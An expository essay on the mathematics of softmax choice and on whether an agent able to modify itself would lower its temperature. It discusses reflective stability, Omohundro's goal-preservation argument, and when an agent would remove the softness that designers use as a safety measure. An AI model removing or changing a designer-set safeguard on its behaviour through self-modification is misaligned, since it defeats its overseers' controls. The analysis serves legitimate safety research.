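# Whether a self-modifying softmax agent would choose to lower its own temperature

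## Softmax choice, temperature and the offer to change it

A softmax agent chooses among its options at random, with a bias toward the better ones. A number called the temperature sets the strength of that bias. The agent almost always takes the best option when the temperature is low, and chooses almost uniformly at random when it is high. Game theorists use the rule to describe players who do not always find their best move, engineers use it to make learning programs try more than one action, and language models use it to pick their next word.

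Suppose that such an agent could change its own temperature. It might leave the temperature alone, raise it, or lower it until its choices were no longer random. This matters because some proposals for safe AI rely on soft optimizers, agents built to favour better outcomes without pushing for the very best one. Softness is a poor safeguard if the agent removes it at the first opportunity. *Understanding Trust*, a paper on which properties of an agent persist over time, says that designers must give a system a desirable property and also ensure that the system has no motive to remove it.

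### The rule and its two limits

Number the options from 1 to n, and let u_i be the utility of option i, a number for how good the option is by the agent's lights. The agent chooses option i with probability

p_i = exp(u_i/T) / [exp(u_1/T) + … + exp(u_n/T)]

Here T is the temperature, a positive number, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The exponential turns every utility, even a negative one, into a positive weight, and dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities that add up to 1. Many authors instead multiply the utility by the inverse temperature, β = 1/T.

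Suppose an agent at T = 1 chooses between two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The weights are 2.718 and 1, so the agent takes the better option with probability 2.718/3.718, or 73.1%, and the worse one with probability 26.9%. It collects 0.731 on average, whereas it would collect 1 if it always took the better option.

The name "softmax" joins "soft" to "argmax", the mathematical term for the option with the highest value. According to *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017), the function first appeared in Luce's work, and most writers credit Bridle with the name. Economists call it logit choice. Physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution and use it to compute how likely a system is to be in a state with a given energy. The term "temperature" comes from this use in physics.

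The probabilities depend on the differences between utilities. Franke and Degen, in *The softmax function*, a tutorial for cognitive scientists, treat this as the key to the rule: the odds of option i over option j are exp((u_i − u_j)/T), whatever other options are available. Options worth 101 and 100 therefore give the same 73.1%. The agent also chooses bad options less often the worse they are. An "epsilon-greedy" agent, by contrast, takes the best option except on a small fixed share of occasions, when it picks at random and is as likely to choose a disastrous option as one that is nearly the best.

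Multiplying every utility by the same number changes the probabilities exactly as dividing the temperature by that number would, as *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes in its analysis of how language models choose words. An agent with utilities of 4 and 0 at T = 1 has the same choice probabilities as one with utilities of 1 and 0 at T = 0.25. A temperature therefore has meaning only relative to a unit of utility. If an agent came to care four times as much about everything, its choices would look as if its temperature had fallen to a quarter of its original value.

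As T grows without bound, every u_i/T approaches zero, so the weights approach equality and each option's probability approaches 1/n. As T falls toward zero, the probability of the best option approaches 1, and in the limit the agent is a maximizer, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. (If options tie for best, the limit divides the probability evenly among them.) The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so "setting the temperature to zero" is shorthand for this limit. How low T must be for the agent to choose reliably depends on the gap in expected utility between the options. At T = 0.25 the agent in the example picks the better option 98.2% of the time, but if the two options differed by only 0.01 it would do so 51% of the time.

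### Measuring the randomness

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_n log p_n)

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and an option with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes entropy as the average amount of information that an observation yields. If an agent is certain to choose one option, watching it choose yields no information, and H is 0. H reaches its maximum, log n, when all n options are equally likely, which for two options is 0.693 nats. The agent in the example, at 73.1%, has an entropy of 0.582 nats, which is much closer to that of a coin flip than the percentage might suggest.

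Relative entropy measures how far one set of probabilities p departs from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = p_1 log(p_1/q_1) + … + p_n log(p_n/q_n)

Relative entropy is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. Here q is usually a default, meaning what the agent would do before deliberating. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats relative entropy as the average information needed to move from the default to the considered choice. If the default is an even split, relative entropy is log n − H(p), the amount by which entropy falls below its maximum, which is 0.111 nats in the example. If the default is instead to take the worse option nine times in ten, the same 73.1% chance of taking the better option gives a relative entropy of 1.13 nats, about ten times as much.

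| Temperature | Chance of the better option | Entropy (nats) | Relative entropy from an even split (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.692 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 0.663 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.582 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.365 | 0.328 |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 0.090 | 0.603 |
| limit at 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.693 |

### Why an agent might choose this way

An agent might follow the softmax rule for at least four reasons. It may be making mistakes, in which case it cares only about the options' values of 1 and 0 but sometimes misjudges them or fumbles the choice, and the 26.9% is error. It may have taste shocks, which are random additions to each option's utility that it sees and cares about, so it picks what is best for it at the time and looks random only to an observer. It may want to spread its choices, and so maximize expected utility plus a term that rewards spread. Or greater accuracy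 may take more information or effort, and the agent doesn't consider going beyond 73.1% worth it.

In a single choice, all four produce the same probabilities. Gao and Pavel derive the softmax formula in two ways. In the first, they add independent random noise to each utility, and the agent takes the option with the largest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side, the result is exactly the softmax rule. This derivation covers both mistakes and taste shocks, because the result doesn't depend on whether the added number is an error about the option or part of its worth. In the second, the agent maximizes expected utility plus T times entropy. This covers an agent that likes variety and, when the default is an even split, an agent that gives up utility to choose more precisely. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) studied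 a wider family of agents rewarded for spreading their choices, in which the extra term for each option depends only on that option's probability.

We therefore can't tell from an agent's behaviour alone why it follows the softmax rule. Gao and Pavel mention experiments in which monkeys' choices fitted the rule, but a good fit leaves open whether the monkeys were erring, enjoying variety or saving effort. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) make the point more generally in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. One can describe an agent by what it does in each situation or by an objective that its actions optimize, and one can construct such an objective for any behaviour. The agent's response to an offer to change its temperature depends on its objective, whereas the 73.1% figure describes only its behaviour.

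Franke and Degen offer two further readings of the formula. On the first, a researcher who knows an agent's average score, but not where its errors come from, adds the fewest assumptions by using softmax. This reading has no bearing on how the agent would view its own temperature. On the second, an agent in a changing world varies its choices to notice when a poor option has become a good one. This agent also wants spread in its choices, but only as a means, and it would presumably stop wanting that spread if the world stopped changing.

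### Three things to turn down

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raises the agent's choice probability in the example from 73.1% to 98.2% under every explanation of softmax choice. But T represents something different in each explanation, and the agent's opinion of the change depends on what T represents.

Lowering the temperature T may be a change to the agent's choice rule. If the agent cares only about utility, but an unreliable mechanism turns its evaluations into actions, lowering T makes that mechanism more reliable. The agent's goal, the option worth 1, stays the same.

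Lowering T may change the agent's objective. If the agent maximizes expected utility plus T times entropy, then T is the amount of expected utility it would give up for one more nat of entropy. Such an agent already does what it wants when it chooses the better option 73.1% of the time, and lowering T would make it want something else. The same is true if the randomness comes from taste shocks, because T then measures the size of the shocks, and shrinking them changes how much the agent likes each option when it chooses.

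The change in temperature may instead be a change in the penalty for precision. An agent that loses T units of utility for each nat by which it departs from its default will choose more accurately when T falls. Its utilities and its way of weighing gains against penalties stay the same. A faster processor or a better instrument would lower T in this way.

An agent can become more accurate because precision takes less effort or because its choice rule makes it work harder, and the two are easy to confuse. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent that searched a million candidate policies for one that was good enough. The number it inspected before accepting one rose roughly in proportion to the inverse temperature, while the gain in utility from further search kept shrinking. In that simulation, a lower temperature meant more search, which takes more computation. An agent could therefore sensibly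 accept a change that reduced the effort precision takes, but decline one that only required it to be more precise.

### Self-modification and reflective stability

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) precisely defines self-modification. A policy is a function from everything that has happened so far to the agent's next action. Each action in the model combines something the agent does to the world with a choice of the policy it will follow from the next step on. An agent leaves itself unmodified by choosing its current policy again. The definition includes a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. It excludes ordinary learning, in which one fixed policy responds to new experience. By the same reasoning, an agent whose program lowers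 its temperature on a schedule is not modifying itself, because the schedule was already part of its policy.

Everitt and colleagues model a second kind of modification, in which the agent picks its next utility function. The two kinds match the distinction between changing a choice rule and changing an objective. Omohundro had argued that an agent will protect its goals because a future self with other goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this for perfect maximizers that foresee the effects of a modification and judge them by their current utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee fails for agents that sometimes take a slightly worse action, as a softmax agent does by definition.

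Under the offer, the agent may set T to any value before it chooses between the two options. It knows what each setting would do and judges the settings by its present objective. Its utilities include no bonus or penalty for modifying itself, as both papers assume.

Two terms describe the possible responses. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when free to rewrite itself or to build a successor, it will choose only designs that are like itself in that respect. Reflective consistency is weaker: the agent approves of a successor of its own kind, but may approve of other kinds too. The standard illustration, which Arbital's *Reflective stability* uses, is a satisficer, an agent content with any plan whose expected utility clears a fixed bar. It will happily build another satisficer. It will just as happily build a maximizer, since a maximizer can be expected to clear the bar,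 so it is consistent without being stable. An agent that values only paperclips is stable in that value, because it builds only successors that share it. (Stability is no compliment, as the example makes plain.)

Some agents fail even the weaker test. Yudkowsky (2010) argues in *Timeless Decision Theory* that on a large class of problems, a causal decision-maker, which judges its acts by their effects, would choose to imitate an agent with a different decision theory if it could.

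Temperature could fall on either side of these distinctions. If both options in the example are worth 0, an agent that cares only about utility does equally well at every temperature. It has no objection to keeping T = 1 or to changing it, so it is consistent but not stable. If the options are worth 1 and 0, the answer depends on what explains the agent's randomness. Yudkowsky (2016) calls a trait a "reflectively consistent degree of freedom" if agents with any variant of it prefer to keep that variant, using "consistent" in the stronger sense. If temperature is such a trait, an agent at T = 1 will keep T = 1, an agent at T = 2 will keep T = 2, and a designer's choice of T will last. Otherwise, the agent may change the T its designer chose.

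We will examine three answers, which depend on why the agent's choices are random. If the randomness is error, the agent gains from every reduction in T and will lower it to its limit of zero. If the agent wants its choices to vary, or its tastes themselves vary, it will keep its current temperature. If precision takes resources, as in economists' models of rational inattention, the agent will welcome a change that makes precision take fewer of them. But it will spend resources on lowering T only until the next improvement in its choices is worth less than the resources required.

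## If the randomness is error, the agent lowers its temperature

Suppose an agent cares only about utility and departs from the best option only by mistake. If it misreads the options' values through Gumbel noise, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28 times the temperature T, so halving T halves the noise. We assume for now that a lower temperature has no downside for the agent and that it responds to the offer without error. It would then ask for a temperature of zero, as a short calculation shows.

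### The value of a lower temperature

The calculation is easier with the inverse temperature, β = 1/T. The agent's expected utility, given its own probabilities, is

E = p_1 u_1 + … + p_n u_n

Suppose β rises slightly. Differentiating the softmax formula gives the rate at which each probability changes:

dp_i/dβ = p_i (u_i − E)

Options better than the agent's current average gain probability, and options worse than it lose probability. To find the effect on expected utility, multiply each rate by u_i and add them up. Because the rates sum to zero, using u_i − E in place of u_i leaves the total unchanged, so

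dE/dβ = p_1 (u_1 − E)² + … + p_n (u_n − E)²

The right-hand side is the variance of utility under the agent's own choices. A variance is never negative, so expected utility never falls as β rises. It stays constant only when every option is equally good, and then the temperature makes no difference to the agent. Friedrich (2025), in *The geometry of moral decision making*, proves the same result for an agent with any default distribution that gives every option some probability, and *A Predictive Theory of Games* uses it to describe players in games.

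With options worth 1 and 0, the agent collects 0.731 on average at T = 1. The variance at that temperature is 0.731 × 0.269, or 0.197, so a small rise in the inverse temperature β adds about a fifth of its size to expected utility. The agent collects 0.881 at T = 0.5 and 0.982 at T = 0.25, and its average approaches 1 as T approaches zero. More than half of the possible gain comes from the first halving of the temperature, and the final step from 0.25 to zero adds only 0.018. This agent has no reason to stop before zero because lowering its temperature uses no resources, though an agent that had to spend resources on precision might stop before the final step.

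Raising β by a small amount d multiplies the odds of option i over option j by exp(d(u_i − u_j)), which is greater than 1 whenever i is the better option. Probability therefore moves from worse options to better ones, and the chance of getting at least any given level of utility never falls. Since the gain doesn't come from accepting more risk, an agent that cared about its bad outcomes more than its average would accept the offer too.

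No other choice rule could do better than softmax in the limit of zero temperature. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) gives the general argument, which comes from Bayesian decision theory. If an agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and judges its acts by expected utility, the expected utility of a random choice is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its options. An average can't exceed its largest member, so choosing at random can at most match the best option. The argument covers many random rules besides softmax.

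### An agent that foresees its mistakes

So far the agent has only had to judge one choice at a time. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, asks how an agent would plan if it knew it would make mistakes later. Ke's agent first picks a menu, which is a set of options, and then picks an option from that menu. It can err at both stages. Because the options are lotteries, Ke can use the standard theory of choice under risk to recover the agent's true utilities from its error-prone choices.

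The central axiom is "rational expectation of mistakes". Take a menu and work out how often the agent would end up with each outcome if it chose from the menu with its usual errors. Then construct a lottery that delivers the same outcomes with the same probabilities but leaves the agent nothing to choose. Ke requires the agent to treat the menu exactly as it would treat that lottery. At T = 1, the menu with options worth 1 and 0 is equivalent to a lottery that pays 1 with probability 73.1%. Together with five other axioms, this implies that the agent values a menu at

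U(menu) = ρ_1 u_1 + … + ρ_n u_n

where ρ_i is the probability that it will choose option i. An agent with taste shocks would value the menu differently. It would expect to take whichever option was best after the shocks, so it would count the shocks as part of what it gets. Two agents that look identical in a single choice can therefore disagree about menus.

In Ke's model, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to φ(u), where u is the option's utility and φ is an increasing function. Ke measures proneness to error by dividing φ by its slope. For a softmax agent, φ(u) = exp(u/T), so by this measure its proneness to error equals its temperature, T, at every level of utility.

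Knowing about its errors doesn't let an agent avoid them. Ke gives the example of an investor who knows roughly how often they invest badly, and how much it costs them, but still can't do better. An agent that can control its temperature can reduce its errors. By the logic of Ke's axiom, it should regard each setting as a lottery: a 73.1% chance of getting 1 at T = 1, an 88.1% chance at T = 0.5, and certainty in the limit as T approaches zero. It prefers certainty to the other lotteries, so it would lower its temperature toward zero.

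Valuing menus this way means that improving an option can lower the menu's value. In Ke's example, with T = 1, the agent values a menu with options worth 2.1 and 1 at about 1.825. A second menu has options worth 2 and −n. Each option in the first menu is better than its counterpart in the second, yet the second menu's value approaches 2 as n grows, and is already 1.994 when n = 5. This happens because the agent almost never mistakes a terrible option for a good one, but often takes one that is only somewhat worse. Similarly, if a menu has options worth 1 and 0, lowering the worse option to −4 raises the menu's value from 0.731 to 0.967.

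Ke shows that the trouble goes well beyond softmax. Suppose that a menu of two options satisfies three conditions:

- **Monotonicity:** making one option better, and the other no worse, makes the menu better.
- **Betweenness:** the menu's value lies between the values of its two options.
- **Reducibility:** as one option becomes unboundedly bad, the menu's value approaches that of the other option.

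No way of valuing menus can satisfy all three. If two options are both worth u, the menu is worth u by betweenness. As one option gets steadily worse, monotonicity requires the menu's value to drop below u and keep falling, but reducibility requires it to return to u. A maximizer also violates monotonicity, but harmlessly, because improving an option it wouldn't have taken leaves the menu's value unchanged. It never loses from an improvement, which gives an error-prone agent another reason to become a maximizer.

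An agent that can lower its temperature only part of the way can lose expected utility by doing so. The derivation above kept the utilities fixed while β changed, but in a two-stage choice the first-stage utilities are the values of menus, which also depend on β. Suppose the agent can choose between a safe option worth 7.5 and a menu with one option worth 7 and a thousand options worth 0. At T = 1, the agent would often choose badly from the menu, so the menu is worth only 3.66. The agent avoids it 98% of the time, and its overall expected utility is 7.42. At T = 0.5, the agent would choose almost perfectly from the menu, so the menu is worth 6.99. Because this is so close to 7.5, the agent enters the menu by mistake 27% of the time, and its overall expected utility falls to 7.37.

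This agent would decline an offer to halve its temperature but accept one to reduce it to zero, which is worth 7.5. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) studies agents that value each later choice at expected utility plus T times entropy, and proves that their actual return never falls as β rises, however many stages there are. But an agent that regards its randomness as error has no reason to add the entropy term.

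### Paying to have options removed

An agent that foresees its mistakes will give up value to have fewer options. For such an agent at T = 1, a menu with options worth 1 and 0 is worth 0.731, and the better option alone is worth 1. It would therefore give up as much as 0.269 to have the worse option removed before it chooses. Ke notes that larger menus hurt such an agent because it may choose a bad option from them. Economists call this a preference for commitment and more often discuss it in connection with temptation.

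How much value the agent would give up to remove an option depends on how bad the option is. At T = 1, it would give up only 0.033 to remove an option worth −4, since it would hardly ever choose that option. It would give up the most, 0.278, to remove an option about 1.28 worse than the best one, because the probability of choosing the worse option times the loss from choosing it is largest at that gap. The number of bad options also matters. If the menu held nine options worth 0 instead of one, the agent would choose the good option only 23.2% of the time, and it would give up as much as 0.768 to remove the other nine.

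Lowering the temperature achieves the same thing without removing any options. In a single known menu, setting the temperature to zero and removing every option but the best are both worth 1. The two differ when the agent doesn't know which menus it will face. To remove bad options, it must identify them in advance for every menu, and if it misreads the options, it may well remove the wrong one. A lower temperature protects it even in menus it has never seen, without it having to identify the bad options. If an agent would give something up to have one bad option removed, it should give up more for a change that makes it less likely to choose any of them.

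### Cases in which randomness pays

All of this supports the claim that an error-prone agent always wants less randomness. But people, including engineers, sometimes add randomness deliberately. Icard mentions AlphaZero, which mastered Go and randomizes when deciding which moves to explore, and asks which assumption of the Bayesian argument fails when randomizing seems sensible.

**Opponents and predictors.** A footballer taking a penalty wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper leaves open. Suppose the kicker gives the left side a score of 1, because shots there have gone in before, and the right side a score of 0. At T = 1 they shoot left 73.1% of the time. A goalkeeper who knows this dives left every time, so the kicker succeeds only with the 26.9% of shots that go right. At T = 0.5 the kicker succeeds 11.9% of the time, and their success rate falls to zero as T approaches zero. As T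 rises, their success rate approaches 50%, the most they can guarantee against a goalkeeper who knows their probabilities. A kicker who must use the softmax rule with these scores would want a higher temperature.

The variance result fails here because a shot to the left becomes worth less as the kicker becomes more likely to take it. Icard excludes such cases from the Bayesian argument by assuming that the agent's choice has no causal effect on the state of the world. If the goalkeeper can't observe the kicker's probabilities but is good at predicting them, the assumption holds, and the Bayesian can reply that the kicker should use everything they know to estimate which way the goalkeeper will dive, then shoot the other way. Icard accepts that this would be better if the kicker could do it. But the kicker has a fraction of a second and may be facing someone shrewder, while shooting left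 or right with equal probability requires no estimate. Icard concludes more generally that if an agent has no time for more thought and the best-looking option involves randomizing, it should take that option.

**Limited memory.** *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known example, the absent-minded driver. Before setting out, a driver plans the trip home along a highway with two exits. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second, which leads home, is worth 4, and passing both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and on reaching one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other.

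Because the driver can't tell the intersections apart, any plan has to prescribe the same thing at both. "Always exit" is worth 0 and "always continue" is worth 1, and no plan without randomness gets the driver home. Now suppose the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, drawing afresh each time. They reach home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so the trip is worth

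4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives 1.25, which beats always continuing.

The two plans without randomness are worth 1 and 0, the same as the options in the earlier example. Suppose the driver applies the softmax rule to those values at each intersection. The table compares the driver's trip with a single choice between 1 and 0.

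| Temperature | Chance of taking the better option | Value in an ordinary choice | Value of the driver's trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit at 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 0.982 | 1.035 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.881 | 1.196 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.731 | 1.321 |
| 1.44 | 66.7% | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 0.622 | 1.327 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.525 | 1.273 |

A driver who starts at T = 1 loses about a quarter of the trip's value by becoming a maximizer over the two simple plans. Given the choice, they would raise their temperature to 1.44.

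Randomness helps here only if it is fresh at each decision. If the driver tossed a coin once, in the bar, and then followed one of the two plans, the trip would be worth an average of 1 and 0, so at most 1. Piccione and Rubinstein, building on Isbell's 1957 work, prove that fresh randomness at each decision can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may return to what looks like the same decision without knowing it has been there before.

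Icard's own example of limited memory is less contrived. An observer watches a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, both equally likely, and has to say which. The observer can store only their current guess. The best rule without randomness is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% forever after. This rule is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but the 99% coin eventually lands tails too, and by 500 tosses the rule does barely better than chance. Hellman and Cover found a better rule in the early 1970s. Whenever the current guess is 90% and the coin lands heads, the observer returns to guessing 99% with a probability of about 3%. After the first few dozen tosses, this observer is right at least 77% of the time, however long the tosses continue. Occasionally returning to 99% at random lets them recover from a misleading tails without keeping a count.

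In both cases the agent may reason perfectly well. Icard regards finite memory as the deeper reason to randomize, because it applies even to an agent that can effortlessly work out the best course of action. Memory can also be a source of error. *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2025) shows that agents who recall a random subset of their past experiences can settle into the same random pattern of choice as standard models with noisy utilities. Better recall would lower these agents' temperature.

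Removing the noise can leave a short-sighted agent worse off, because the noise makes it explore. Suppose a diner will eat ten times at a restaurant where the usual dish is worth 0.6. Another dish, which they have never tried, is worth 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, and one taste will reveal which. Until then, its expected value is 0.3, so a maximizer that considers only the next meal orders the usual dish ten times and collects 6. An equally short-sighted softmax agent with T = 0.2 has an 18% chance of trying the new dish at each meal until it has tasted it. This agent still makes mistakes afterwards, but it collects 6.19 on average.

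### Randomizing on purpose

A maximizer can handle most of these cases, because its best option can be to toss a coin and act on the result. If the driver may choose a probability of continuing, as well as either of the two simple plans, a maximizer will continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3. The kicker can choose to shoot left with probability one half. In the restaurant, a maximizer that looks ahead needs no randomness. It orders the new dish at the first meal and then sticks with the better dish, which is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 × 0.6, or 6.78. The softmax diner did better than the short-sighted maximizer only because both judged the new dish by a single meal.

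On this view, the cases support randomness that an agent chooses for a purpose, not a fixed temperature. Each problem calls for a different amount of randomness: none in the ordinary choice, a two-thirds chance of continuing in the driver's trip, and an even split in the penalty. Suppose an agent faces one ordinary choice between payoffs of 1 and 0 and one trip as the absent-minded driver. If it must use a single temperature for both, the best is T = 0.62, which earns a total of 2.08. An agent that maximizes in the ordinary choice and randomizes only on the trip earns 2.33.

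Some animals appear to use randomness selectively. Icard describes experiments by Machado in which pigeons pecked a left and a right key and received food according to how balanced their sequence of pecks was. When they had to balance single pecks, the birds learned to alternate. When they had to balance pairs, they learned with slightly more difficulty to peck left twice and then right twice. For groups of three, the simplest perfect solution was a cycle of eight pecks. None of the birds found it, and almost all came to peck in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from chance. The birds followed a fixed pattern when they could manage one and randomized when the pattern demanded too much memory, a change that a constant rate of error would not produce.

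I think the reply succeeds in the ordinary case, but it assumes that the agent can do several things that some agents can't.

This assumes the agent has a source of randomness. Icard gives it free access to a perfect randomizing device, and then asks where a real agent would find one. A clock's second hand will do for some purposes, and the firing of neurons in the brain may be close to random. But if the noise in an agent's choices is its only source of randomness, removing the noise leaves it without a randomizing device. The agent would do best to move the noise out of its choices and into something it could consult at will. If it can't, it should keep a positive temperature for as long as it expects to need randomness. A program that computes random-looking numbers wouldn't help the absent-minded driver, because the program has to store its place in the sequence. A driver who can't remember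 passing an intersection would restart it from the same place and get the same answer twice.

The agent must also be able to commit to the coin's result. After the coin has landed, a maximizer can still ask whether the selected act is the best one available. The kicker's coin may land on left when the kicker has a hunch that the goalkeeper will dive left. If the kicker follows the hunch, the coin offers no protection, because a good predictor will exploit the hunches. The agent can't overrule the noise in a softmax choice this way, because the noise is part of the choice itself.

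The driver has a similar problem. Suppose they leave the bar intending to continue with probability 2/3. At an intersection, they may reason that they are more likely to be at the first one, which they always reach, than at the second, which they reach two times in three. That gives a 60% chance of being at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that a driver with these beliefs, who may now choose a new probability for the rest of the trip, would prefer to continue with probability 1/3. A driver who switched to 1/3 at both intersections would average only 1, no better than always continuing. If the driver could adjust only their temperature, they would raise it as far as possible, continue half the time and average 1.25.

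Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reject this diagnosis. They agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but find no inconsistency between the two. If Piccione and Rubinstein are right, the driver should set their temperature in the bar and then disable the control, to avoid changing their mind on the road. A driver who reasons correctly doesn't need this protection if Aumann, Hart and Perry are right.

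Finally, the agent has to recognize when randomness would help, which may take a lot of computation. The restaurant problem took one line of arithmetic, but Icard notes that exact planning in such problems quickly becomes intractable as they grow. An agent that can't plan its exploration may reasonably leave a little noise in its choices, for much the same reason that the kicker settles for an even chance.

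An agent with any of these handicaps may keep a positive temperature, or even raise it, but only because of the handicap. The absent-minded driver's best temperature is 1.44 as long as they can't tell the intersections apart, and Piccione and Rubinstein forbid them any external aid to memory. If the driver could record the first intersection in a notebook, they could continue there, exit at the next one and collect 4 every time, so they would no longer need the noise.

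## If the randomness is wanted, the agent keeps it

The absent-minded driver wants noise only because of a poor memory, and wouldn't want it if they had a notebook. Other agents have no such defect to make up for. Suppose a diner likes curry one unit more than soup on average, but their appetite for each dish changes daily. They know their appetite when they order, and they always choose the dish they would enjoy more that evening. A waiter who can't see their appetite finds that they order curry 73.1% of the time, and wrongly concludes that they choose at random.

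### Tastes that vary

The diner has taste shocks. Each option is really worth u_i + ε_i to them, where ε_i is a fresh shock that averages zero, and they take the option with the larger total. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale T, the larger total averages

V = T log[exp(u_1/T) + … + exp(u_n/T)]

This quantity is the soft value. With options worth 1 and 0 and T = 1, it equals log(3.718), or 1.313. An agent that ignored its shocks and always took the option with the higher u would average only 1, because that option's shocks average zero. Removing the apparent randomness would lower the agent's average by 0.313, or almost a quarter.

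The loss comes entirely from the 26.9% of occasions on which the agent takes the option with u = 0. On those occasions that option's total averages 1.313, while the option with the higher u would have given the agent about 0.15. An agent like this already takes the best option every time, including on these occasions, so a more reliable choice mechanism would not improve its choices.

### An objective that rewards spread

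The perturbed-utility interpretation needs no shocks. Here the agent wants its choices to vary, and it picks its probabilities p to maximize

E[u] + T·H(p)

where E[u] is expected utility under p. Let q stand for the softmax probabilities at temperature T. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives u_i = V + T log q_i. Substituting this into the objective gives the score of any policy p:

E[u] + T·H(p) = V − T·KL(p‖q)

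A policy's score is the soft value minus T times the policy's relative entropy from softmax. Relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so softmax is the only policy that reaches the soft value, the highest possible score.

In the example, the agent's total of 1.313 is 0.731 in expected utility plus 0.582 in entropy. A maximizer gets 1 in expected utility and no entropy, for a total of 1. A fair coin gets 0.5 plus 0.693, or 1.193. So if this agent had to give up the softmax rule, it would rather toss a coin than always take the better option.

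Compare the error-prone agent, which gains from every rise in the inverse temperature β at a rate equal to the variance of its utility. The agent that values spread gets the same gain in expected utility but loses entropy. If it moves to a new temperature T′, a further small rise in β changes its score at the rate

Var(u) × (1 − T/T′)

with the variance taken at T′. When T′ is above T, the rate is positive and the agent would like to cool down. When T′ is below T, it would like to warm up. The two effects cancel at T′ = T, the temperature it already has.

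Some people seem to want their choices to vary. In an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, 29% of subjects paid to have a coin choose for them. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker gave subjects two copies of the same menu, and some deliberately chose a different item from each. Changing tastes can't easily explain this, since the subjects made both choices at the same time.

### Hedging against one's own utility

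*Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) derives an agent's desire for entropy from uncertainty about its own utility. The agent knows a baseline utility u_i for each option, but the option actually gives it u_i + ε_i. Unlike the diner, it doesn't see the shock ε_i before it chooses. It also has no probabilities for the shocks, so it prepares for a bad case.

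Fudenberg and colleagues model the bad case as a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature, who picks the shocks to make the agent's average as low as possible. Low shocks are expensive for Nature. In the version that produces softmax, a shock of ε_i costs Nature T exp(−ε_i/T), which climbs steeply as ε_i falls. It pays Nature to hold down the options that the agent takes often and to leave generous shocks on those it neglects. Nature's best shock for option i is

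ε_i = −T log p_i

The average of these shocks under the agent's own probabilities is T·H(p). The agent's worst-case score is therefore its expected utility plus T times entropy, plus a constant that doesn't affect any comparison.

At T = 1, Nature adds a bonus of 0.313 to the better option and 1.313 to the worse one. Each option's utility plus its bonus is then 1.313, so Nature gains nothing by knowing which one the agent prefers. If the agent always took the better option, Nature would give that option no bonus and the other an unlimited one. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the same formula can describe an agent that wants to avoid regret and worries that the largest bonus is on the option it was least likely to pick.

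The value of hedging depends on when Nature moves. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2014), in an earlier draft with the same title, suppose that the agent assigns some probability to Nature moving before the draw. The entropy term shrinks in proportion to that probability. If the probability is one half, an agent with T = 1 behaves as if T were 0.5 and takes the better option 88.1% of the time. If Nature always moves after seeing the draw, randomizing gives no protection, and the agent always takes the better option.

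The hedge also disappears if the agent learns its utility. Once it knows both shocks, it always chooses the option with the larger total, and an observer would say that its temperature had fallen to zero. But its policy is the same as before, so the agent has only learned something, not modified itself.

A hedging agent, judging cautiously in advance, would see no value in learning its utility. If the agent will know the shocks, Nature's best choice is again 0.313 and 1.313, which makes the totals equal and leaves the agent with 1.313. The hedge already secures that amount, so the agent has no reason to give up anything to learn its utility, and no reason to avoid learning it.

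If the agent set T to zero before learning the shocks, it would act with more confidence than it has, and its worst-case score would fall from 1.313 to 1. It would therefore refuse to lower its temperature, but it could accept information about the shocks, which would make the temperature irrelevant. A designer who sees a soft agent of this kind decline to modify itself shouldn't conclude that it will stay soft as it learns.

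### Whose objective judges the change

The soft value rises with the temperature. Differentiating it gives

dV/dT = H(p)

so it grows at a rate equal to the agent's entropy, 0.582 at T = 1 in the example. This looks like a reason to raise the temperature. An agent at T = 2 has a soft value of 1.948, and one at T = 10 has a soft value of 7.444. But these figures credit each future self with its own, greater fondness for spread, and the agent deciding now doesn't share that fondness.

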